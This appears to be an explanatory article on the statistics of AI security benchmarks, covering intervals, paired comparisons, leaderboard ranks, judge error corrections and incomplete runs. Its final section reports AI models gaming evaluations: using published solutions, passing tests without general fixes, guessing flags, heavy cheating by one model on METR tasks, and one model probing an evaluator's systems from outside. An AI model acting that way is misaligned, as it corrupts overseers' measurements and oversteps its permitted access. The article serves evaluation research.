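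If the 14 disagreements are instead in 14 different scenarios, the interval shrinks to 8 plus or minus 6.4, and the p-value stays at 0.057. Both arrangements are possible with the same successes against A, so the design effect for A's rate can't show how much clustering matters for the comparison. That depends mostly on scenarios in which only one system is vulnerable, because those in which both are vulnerable largely cancel out.

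### The probability that B is safer

Given a prior, a Bayesian calculation gives the probability that B is safer. Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of pairs of true rates from the two posterior distributions and count how often A's rate is higher. With uniform priors and no pairing, the probability that B is safer is about 94%. Subtracting the p-value from 1 doesn't give this probability, and the p-value itself isn't the probability that the systems are equal.

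The paired data give a higher figure, 98.2%. This is the probability that the share of disagreements that go against A exceeds one half, based on a uniform prior over the four outcomes in the table, which gives the share a Beta(12, 4) posterior. A more sceptical prior, equivalent to five earlier disagreements in each direction, lowers the probability to 95%. If the disagreements cluster as in the first arrangement above, a normal approximation gives about 93%.

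These percentages only concern which system has the lower rate. B counts as safer even if its true rate is only 0.1 points lower, and the possibility that the two rates are exactly equal gets no weight. The size of the difference also matters when deciding whether to pay for a switch to B.

Bowyer and colleagues tested paired comparisons on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. The Bayesian intervals had good coverage, while the normal and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the nominal level at the small sizes. They drew the correlation between the two models uniformly from −1 to 1, so in half the simulated pairs the models tended to succeed on opposite questions. Such pairs are rare in practice if Miller is right about positive correlations. The simulation is good evidence against using normal intervals for a few dozen cases, but weaker evidence of how much pairing helps.

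### Many comparisons and leaderboard ranks

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate, 20 independent comparisons between equally safe systems have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops when a p-value fails by exceeding its threshold. Suppose a team tests four defences against an undefended system and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two defences pass and the third fails, so the procedure stops. Without the correction, the third would have passed too. The guarantee holds even if the tests are related, as they are here because all the defences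 are tested on the same cases.

This correction makes it hard for a small benchmark to show a significant difference. Comparing every pair of 13 models takes 78 tests, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.00064. The exact McNemar test can't reach that with fewer than 12 disagreements between two models, even if the same model does better in all of them. A team that cares about one comparison should name it before running the test and treat the rest as exploratory.

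Leaderboards involve all these comparisons at once, usually without a correction for multiple comparisons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, or 1,431 pairs. If all 54 were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 72 false positives.

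On prompt injection, iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Carbon came second at 2.5%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, and the tracker's front page doesn't state the number of prompt injection cases. Without pairing, it would take about 45,000 independent cases per model for the interval around the 0.2-point gap to exclude zero. In the most favourable paired result, every case that broke Argon would also break Carbon. The exact test would then need six more cases that broke only Carbon to show a difference, and if those six are 0.2% of the total, the benchmark needs about 3,000 cases. Unless it is that large, the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. The gap to the most vulnerable model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%, would be clear with 20 cases.

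*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Averaged over the scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never elsewhere would score 0.8%, so the order of these two may depend on a handful of runs in one or two scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, is clearly worse than both.

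The top system on a leaderboard also tends to score better than its true rate. If ten systems all had a true attack success rate of 5% and each ran on its own 100 cases, the lowest measured rate would average about 2% and the highest between 8% and 9%. The top system would probably score worse on a new set of cases.

A range of ranks shows the uncertainty in a system's position, which a single rank hides. The range depends on how many other systems are clearly safer, and how many clearly less safe, after Holm's correction. On a leaderboard of ten systems, if two are clearly safer than a given system and three are clearly less safe, its rank is between 3 and 7.

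### Rates that don't measure the same thing

All these methods assume that both rates come from the same kind of test. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, that published attack success rates often come from different kinds of test. Promptfoo, a company that makes security-testing software, goes through their examples in the post *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, under the headings of attempt budget, prompts and judge.

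One study of a jailbreak method generated 392 outputs per request, eight from each of 49 settings, and counted a success if any was harmful. It compared this with a rival method that got only one output. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed 98% of the time with 392 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Chouldechova and colleagues also reran plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. With 50 samples per request at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. A sophisticated attack with the same number of samples has to exceed that rate to show an improvement over plain requests.

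The prompts can also inflate a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts from one jailbreak benchmark against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline requests and two acceptable ones. The benchmark's reported success rates on leading models in this category were above 80%, but helping to write a campaign email isn't necessarily a failure. Running the prompts without an attack is an easy way to check for this problem, because a high "success" rate there means the test isn't measuring the attack.

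Judges add a subtler problem. Suppose attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time. Against one system, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives an observed rate of 46%. Against the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases, yet it creates a gap of 14 points. More cases would make the interval around that false gap narrower. (The next section covers corrections for judge error.)

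Promptfoo suggests converting an attack success rate (ASR) for $K$ attempts to an approximate rate per attempt, $1-(1-\mathrm{ASR})^{1/K}$, but warns that this assumes independent attempts with equal chances of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Converting the 63% rate gives about 1% per attempt, about a fifth of the measured 4.7%, because some cases are much harder to break than others.

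Developers' safety documents rarely allow a direct comparison of their models. VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 on a Gray Swan benchmark, an adaptive attack tool and its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5. No statistical method can determine from these results which model is safer. A direct comparison requires running both models on the same cases, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, and checking that the judge is equally accurate on both.

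### How many cases to write

The size of a benchmark should depend on what its authors want to learn. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, the normal approximation gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

A margin of 5 points around a rate of 20% requires 246 independent cases. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires four times as many, or 984. With the design effect of 2.2 from the earlier example, the 5-point margin requires 541 cases, which takes 109 scenarios of five cases each.

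Planning a comparison also involves power, the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the number of cases per system is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{(p_A-p_B)^2},$$

where $V$ is $p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)$ for an unpaired comparison. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance between the two systems' verdicts on the same case.

| True rates | Cases per system, unpaired | Cases, paired with a correlation of 0.5 |
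|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 197 | 103 |
| 20% and 12% | 326 | 167 |
| 5% and 2% | 586 | 320 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 1,223 |

Other standard formulas give 199 to 219 for the first unpaired figure, so planning for about 200 cases is reasonable. The counts in the table are for independent cases, and more are needed when cases share scenarios.

If two systems' true rates are 20% and 12%, a benchmark of 100 independent cases has only about a 34% chance of detecting the difference without pairing, and about a 59% chance with pairing. When power is this low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the difference. Here, the unpaired interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is about 10 points or more, which overstates the true gap of 8 points.

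Miller's version of the formula accounts for repeated attempts. In an example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. The gain is smaller if most cases always succeed or always fail.

Miller also concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example miscalculates the variance of the difference between the models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12, not 1/9, so the answer should be about 727 questions. Most security benchmarks have fewer cases than that. Their developers can write more, or accept that the benchmark only detects large differences and state how large. The second choice is reasonable, since a 20-point gap between two defences is worth knowing about, but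 it doesn't justify ranking systems by single-point differences on 100 cases.

### Stopping early

A fixed-size interval assumes that the number of cases didn't depend on the results. Stopping when the result looks good breaks this assumption, and each look at the data adds another chance of getting the desired result by luck.

Suppose a vendor wants to advertise an ASR below 5%, and the system's true rate is exactly 5%. The one-sided bound supports the claim after 59 cases with no successes, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. A vendor who picks one of these sizes in advance has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a vendor who starts with 59 cases and extends the test to the next size each time the system fails has a 7.5% chance of passing by the second look, 9.3% by the third and 10.6% by the fourth. Readers couldn't distinguish the resulting bound from one based on a size chosen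 in advance unless the vendor had registered the planned size or disclosed every look.

Testers who need to check results before the run ends can fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% false-positive rate among them. They can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Optimal stopping*, a 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute, introduces optstop, an open-source tool that applies this second rule and works with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

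Optstop tracks credible intervals at two levels, for repeated runs of a task and for groups of tasks. A hierarchical model combines the tasks in a group and accounts for differences in how many times each was run. Sampling stops if the interval is narrower than a target set in advance or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its full budget. The tasks must be in random order because the early results could otherwise come mostly from easy tasks.

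A precision rule isn't completely neutral for success rates, because intervals are narrower at low rates. With a uniform prior and a target width of 10 points, testing would stop after 34 cases if none succeeded, but would need roughly 240 cases at a success rate of 20%. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 71% chance that the first 34 cases contain no success and testing ends before finding the weakness. AISI recognises this danger, and optstop requires more data when the estimated rate falls below 1%, a safeguard that matters more for security than for most other uses of the tool.

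AISI reports that stopping early saved 57% to 97% of planned trials across nine test conditions, with little effect on the scores. The benchmarks it names cover mathematics, science and writing. The abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) adds that the design had 200 items with ten runs each, and that the savings depend on the design. Running each item once would already have saved 90% of those 2,000 trials. A security benchmark with 100 cases and one attempt at each has no repeat runs to cut, so stopping early means leaving out cases. Early stopping is more promising for tests with many attempts per case.

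AISI suggests trying early stopping first on finished evaluations, then in a "shadow mode" that runs the full evaluation and reports what stopping early would have saved. Two systems being compared should face the same cases in the same random order and stop at the same point. If they stop at different points, some cases will have a verdict for only one system and can't be used in the paired analysis.

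## Errors in the verdicts

Every interval so far assumes the recorded verdicts are correct. If the judge makes mistakes, the interval describes how often the judge reports a success, which may differ from how often attacks succeed. Suppose attacks succeed on 8% of cases, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 95% of failures. It will report a success on about 11.8% of cases. With 10,000 cases, the 95% interval around that figure is 11.2% to 12.4%, so the true rate lies well outside it. Running more cases makes the interval narrower but doesn't move it towards 8%.

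The judge correctly labels 90% of true successes (its sensitivity) and 95% of true failures (its specificity).

### How judges go wrong

Most prompt injection benchmarks use a program to judge the results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compares five benchmarks, four of which mainly check the environment's final state or the agent's tool calls against a fixed pattern. Such a program always gives the same verdict on the same run, and injected text can't change the rule it applies, so its errors come from how the rule was written.

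Because AgentDojo's success rule is strict, *Render Before Reading* adds a relaxed rate that also counts calls to the harmful tool with wrong or incomplete arguments. A final-state check also records a failure for any goal no agent could achieve. AgentDojo guards against this by running each injection task as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

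Agent Security Bench (ASB), another benchmark of attacks on agents, has a looser rule that counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the attacker's tool. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), the agent also refused in 5% to 28% of these successes. Such cases are real successes if the call itself does the damage, but not if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent went along with the attacker.

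String matching takes the least computation of any method for judging text. A typical rule searches for stock refusal phrases and records a successful attack if it finds none, so it wrongly counts a refusal in unusual words as a success.

A language model can recognise an unusual refusal, but it can also mistake safe responses for unsafe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, compared a language-model judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, a specificity of 86%. All 43 began with a refusal and then gave harmless related content, such as advice on prevention. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses.

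In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge erred more often in the other direction, missing 26 violations and raising 10 false alarms in 270 responses. The study reports error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but both are percentages of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply about 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones, so the judge was wrong on about 13% of each. A correction that assumed a specificity of 96.3% instead of about 87% would account for far too few false alarms.

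Two safety experts who labelled those 270 responses also disagreed on some of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Human labels are the usual standard for measuring other judges, so the labellers need a written definition of success and a way to settle disagreements.

Repeated attempts make false positives more serious. If a case counts as broken when any attempt succeeds, a judge with 95% specificity has a 40% chance of reporting a break after ten failed attempts, and a 99% chance after 100. These figures assume independent errors, and the chances would be lower for a judge that repeats the same mistakes on a case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusted attack success rates for the probability that a flagged response was truly harmful. In one comparison, the adjustment moved an attack that samples many responses from the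 highest success rate to the lowest.

### Correcting the rate

Let $\theta$ be the true rate and $p$ the rate that the judge reports, with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$. The judge reports a success either when it recognises a real one or when it mislabels a failure:

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

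For system B, the observed success rate is 12%. With a judge sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. Of 100 cases, about 8.2 are true successes, and the judge correctly labels about 7.4 of them. It also labels about 4.6 of the 91.8 failures as successes, so more than a third of B's 12 recorded successes are probably false.

False positives dominate here because failures are so much more common than successes. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% moves B's corrected rate only from 8.2% to 9.3%, but lowering the specificity from 95% to 90% cuts it to 2.5%. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the judge overstates the rate whenever the true rate is below

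$$\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)},$$

which is 33% for this judge. At a true rate of 1%, about 85% of the recorded successes would be false.

Low sensitivity matters most when the judge reports no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that recognised about a fifth of known failure patterns in customer-service conversations. It argues that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. If labels had established a sensitivity of exactly 20%, the upper bound for zero successes in 100 cases would rise from 2.95% to 14.8%.

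### The judge's own uncertainty

A judge's specificity is an estimate. If the 95% comes from 40 failed attacks that people labelled, of which the judge got 38 right, the Wilson interval for the specificity is 83.5% to 98.6%. At a specificity of 98.6%, system B's corrected rate is 12%. At 88%, false positives alone would produce the 12% that the judge reported, so the corrected rate is zero.

An interval for the true rate has to include both sources of error. Lee and colleagues use an approximate variance that does so:

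$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, and people have labelled $m_0$ true failures and $m_1$ true successes to measure the judge. If the sensitivity is estimated from 36 correct verdicts in 40, the specificity term for B is almost as large as the sampling term. With 500 cases, the specificity term would be nearly five times as large as the sampling term. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error of the corrected rate would be 3.7 percentage points, and only more human labels could reduce it.

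If the judge's error rates were known exactly, B's interval would be 2.4% to 17.4%. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula with small-sample adjustments, which widens the interval to between 0% and 18.8%. They also suggest choosing how to divide the labels between successful and failed attacks. At low attack success rates, most should go to failed attacks, because the judge's specificity matters more.

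A simulation does the same job and is easier to adapt. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the observed rate, sensitivity and specificity from beta distributions with Jeffreys priors and applies the correction to each draw. For system B:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def draw(correct, total):
    return rng.beta(correct + 0.5, total - correct + 0.5, 200_000)

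observed, sens, spec = draw(12, 100), draw(36, 40), draw(38, 40)
true_rate = (observed + spec - 1) / (sens + spec - 1)
print(np.percentile(true_rate.clip(0, 1), [2.5, 97.5]))  # 0 to about 0.18
```

In about a tenth of the draws, the false positives account for everything the judge reported. The beta draws allow for errors even if the judge gets all 40 right, whereas resampling the labels does not.

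This code treats B's cases as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles related items by resampling whole papers, along with the sensitivity and specificity, in each round. For a security benchmark, the equivalent is to resample whole scenarios.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of $m$ cases that the judge also labels. The method then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the rate it reports on the other cases:

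$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j),$$

where $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ the human one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the judge reports 12% on 100 cases. On 40 further cases it reports five successes where people find four, so it overcounts by 2.5 points and the corrected rate is 9.5%. The judge doesn't have to be a language model. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses the method to correct a rule-based program that extracts answers from text.

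A tuned version starts from the human labels and gives the judge's verdicts more weight the better they predict those labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas to a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true rate of 8.2%, and 40 randomly chosen cases with human labels.

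| Method | Standard error with 100 other cases | Standard error with 1,000 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 4.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |

With 100 other cases, the Rogan-Gladen correction and the untuned method are both less precise than using the 40 human labels alone. The tuned method is more precise, but these comparisons rely on large-sample approximations, and the 40 labeled cases would contain only about three true successes.

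*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends combining human and machine verdicts only when there are too many items to grade by hand. With 100 cases, people can often check every verdict, which is better than any correction. Otherwise, Arawjo recommends having people label 30 or more randomly chosen cases, and never fewer than 15. Testers should also adjust the judge's prompt on separate cases, because a judge tuned on the labelled ones will look more accurate than it is.

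A judge that agrees closely with people can still need the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulated settings, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference between two equal systems about 37% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the benchmark itself, or at least from cases of the same mix. The Rogan-Gladen correction does have the advantage that it can use labels from elsewhere, provided that the judge's error rates are the same there. A team could then measure those rates once and reuse them for every system it tests.

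*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison in which a judge's error rates differed between models. On biology questions, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers, barely better than guessing, and to 1.38 for another's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong answer about which was better on these questions.

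In the invented benchmark, if the judge has 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity on both systems, the corrected gap between A and B is 9.4 points. If its specificity is instead 90% on A's runs and 99% on B's, the corrected rates are 12.5% and 12.4%, so almost no gap remains. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge separately on each system before sharing any labels.

### *When Scanners Lie*

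In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reported success rate depends on the judge. They ran 25 attack categories from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, three times against each of three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They labelled every response with Garak's default judge for its category, usually a fixed rule, and again with Grok-4.1, a language model given a general description of what counts as success.

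The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. Both judges scored the same responses, so the reported rate in the categories with the most disagreement depended largely on the choice of judge.

To check which judge was wrong when they disagreed, Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 categories without access to the earlier verdicts. The verdicts from Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2's labels 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1's matched them 89% of the time. The researchers call these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with a third automated judge. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 had reported ten false successes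 and missed four real ones.

The two language models may share some mistakes, which would make Grok-4.1 look more accurate than it is. Shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as the one on Misleading, where agreement was 2% for Garak's judge and 94% for Grok-4.1. Garak's judges did better in four categories, and the best overall result came from replacing 17 of the 22 judges. Cost is a weak reason to keep the inaccurate judges, since replacing all 22 would have added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

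Erez and colleagues also put an "evaluator-induced" interval around each success rate. It extends above and below the rate by the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so if they disagreed on 20% of responses, a rate of 50% would get an interval of 30% to 70%. The abstract says that rates can vary by up to ±33%, but the 59.5% agreement in the category called Topic implies about ±40 points.

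This is the furthest the rate could move on the same responses if GPT-5.2's verdicts replaced Grok-4.1's and all the disagreements went one way. It isn't a confidence interval, because it has no stated coverage and doesn't account for chance in which prompts were tested. Disagreements often go in both directions. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, reran ASB after changing only a random seed that affected the order of the agent's tools. Up to 17% of an agent's verdicts changed, but the changes partly cancelled out and its success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points.

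The symmetric interval also doesn't show the direction of the error. *SARSteer*'s judge disagreed with people on 9.2% of responses, and nearly all the errors were false alarms, so its rate was 8 points too high. Publishing the four counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity would show both the direction and the size of the error.

### Runs without a clean verdict

Some runs end before the judge has anything meaningful to assess, because a server times out, a test environment crashes or the agent gets stuck. If 10 of system B's 88 recorded failures were really timeouts, its success rate across cases would depend on how the testers count those timeouts.

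| How the 10 timeouts count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failed attacks | 12 of 100, or 12% | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| Excluded | 12 of 90, or 13.3% | 7.8% to 21.9% |
| As successful attacks | 22 of 100, or 22% | 15.0% to 31.1% |

If system A had 20 successes and no timeouts, B would look safer under the first two rules and slightly more dangerous under the third. None of the three intervals accounts for uncertainty about which rule is right.

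Counting every broken run as a failed attack can make attack success rates misleadingly low. Bounite and Iklassov found that ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% when the model's server had rejected all 400 requests. Under this rule, a defence that made the server reject requests would appear to stop every attack. Bounite and Iklassov propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing.

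Excluding broken runs is better when the cause is unrelated to the attack, but the attack may be the cause. A planted instruction could send the agent into an endless loop until it times out, and excluding that run would remove a case where the attack had an effect. The safest course is to publish the main rate alongside the range between counting all unclear runs as failures and counting them all as successes, which here is 12% to 22%. For a system with no recorded successes and 30 timeouts in 100 cases, excluding the timeouts raises the one-sided upper bound from 2.95% to 4.2%.

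Whether an incomplete run should count depends on why it didn't finish. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, excludes infrastructure failures from every rate and reports how many there were. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) keeps two runs that reached a ten-step limit. Both choices are defensible, since a step limit is part of the system under test and a provider's outage usually isn't.

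Whether to count runs in which the agent never reaches the planted text depends on what is being measured. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, excludes these runs so that a weak agent doesn't look safe. That makes sense for measuring whether an agent resists an attack it has seen, but the runs should be counted when measuring how often an attack would do harm in normal use.

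Refusals are valid results when the test measures whether an attack can make a system misbehave. In a test of hacking ability, a refusal doesn't show that the model lacked the skill. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in phone apps, recorded safety refusals in 25% of one Claude agent's runs and 42% of another's, counting only runs with a transcript. It reports the refusals separately and leaves the main score unchanged. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) likewise counts refused attempts at hacking exercises as failures and also reports the refusal rate. Readers can then see that a low score may understate what the model could do without its safeguards.

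ASB also counts an agent that does nothing as having resisted the attack, even though the agent has failed its user. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests, one defence stopped many attacks on an agent, but in 69% of those cases the agent made no tool call.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents that use tools, sets out a rule for incomplete runs. Each rate is reported with the number of successes, valid runs, invalid runs and technical failures. Technical failures include timeouts that persist after a fixed number of retries, crashed test environments and runs in which the defence was never called. If these failures exceed 5% of a result, the result moves from the main table to an appendix that gives the causes. A rate with no eligible runs is reported as "N/A", not zero.

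System B's ten timeouts would put it over that 5% limit. The limit is still generous for a well-defended system, because five unclear runs in 100 could raise a 1% attack success rate to 6%. The counts are more useful than the cut-off because readers can use them to work out the range.

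## What others have found by reading traces

Correcting a rate for judge errors requires people to read runs and decide what happened in them. Government institutes, nonprofits and academics have done this for many benchmarks. Some found errors too small to matter, while others found errors larger than the result's sampling error.

Most of these audits cover hacking and coding benchmarks, where a success counts in the AI system's favour. Usually the fault is that the system can score through a shortcut, without the skill the task was meant to measure, so it looks more capable than it is. The equivalent fault in a test of defences is an attack wrongly scored as successful, which makes the system look less safe than it is.

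Some evaluators audit their own logs, which they may never publish. Outsiders audit traces that someone else has published, and only the outsiders' findings are evidence of what publishing traces adds.

### Evaluators reading their own logs

In late 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice. According to *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each trace, along with a list of known shortcuts, the intended solution and the original score. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating on a scale of 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which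 cheating had led to a success.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Shortcut | Share of runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 40 | Finding published solutions online | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 15 | Causing the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 498 | Reading a later version of the code | 0.1% |
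| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passing the tests without a general fix | 0.2% |

These are shares of all runs, so removing the shortcuts lowers the success rate by the same number of percentage points. If agents had succeeded in 30% of the CVE-Bench runs, the rate would fall to about 25%.

The percentages also pool several models, which hides how much cheating varied between them. All five SWE-bench runs that passed without a general fix came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and made up 1% of its runs. Three of the four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 and the other from o3. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks.

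Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. In one Cybench analysis, all 14 models tried to guess a flag, the secret string that proves a solution, on at least one task, and none of the guesses were right. The instructions were partly to blame. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its Cybench prompt had never told models not to look up solutions.

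AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. A language model read the traces of five models on hacking tasks and flagged any action outside a task's scope or against its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, which range from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, the Wilson intervals would be 5.7% to 10.6% and 11.3% to 17.5%, so the two models' rates probably differ. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

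The rate of cheating attempts can't be used to correct a score, because many attempts fail and AISI removes the effect of any that succeed. Its staff read transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating remains in those results. The attempts can still be serious. When a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

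Reading failed runs can uncover the opposite error, a score that understates what a model can do. In 2025 AISI analysed 6,390 traces from nine models, which had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. About 30% of one model's traces were unusually long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals, typically entered with the tool for submitting a flag. That model used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. If the refusals had nothing to do with a task's difficulty, the success rate on the remaining attempts would be about 1.4 times the recorded rate.

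Cheating can also leave an evaluator without a usable estimate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. There are over 100 of these tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended on how it counted the runs with detected cheating.

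| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the first interval is 3.5 times its estimate, but counting the cheating runs as successes multiplies the estimate by at least about 24. Leaving those runs out is no better, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

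METR is independent of OpenAI, but it was reviewing its own runs. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change the post's conclusions.

### Outsiders reading published traces

Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, searched traces from several public benchmarks. Their tool, Meerkat, groups similar traces and then has a language-model agent compare them, which can reveal patterns that no single trace contains. The researchers confirmed its findings by hand.

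On Cybench, they found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), across 13 tasks and four models. They describe this as about four times the previous estimates, including CAISI's. But CAISI found its four cases in a different set of runs, and its 0.3% is a share of all runs, not just successful ones. The comparison therefore gives little indication of how many cases CAISI's reviewers missed.

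The larger finding concerned Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. In March 2026 the top entry on its leaderboard, ForgeCode, passed 364 of 445 runs (81.8%). The agent had received an instruction file from outside the benchmark, which contained the answer on at least two tasks. Stein and colleagues replaced every run that mentioned the file with results from the next-best entry that used the same model. ForgeCode's pass rate fell to 71.7%, and it dropped to 14th place.

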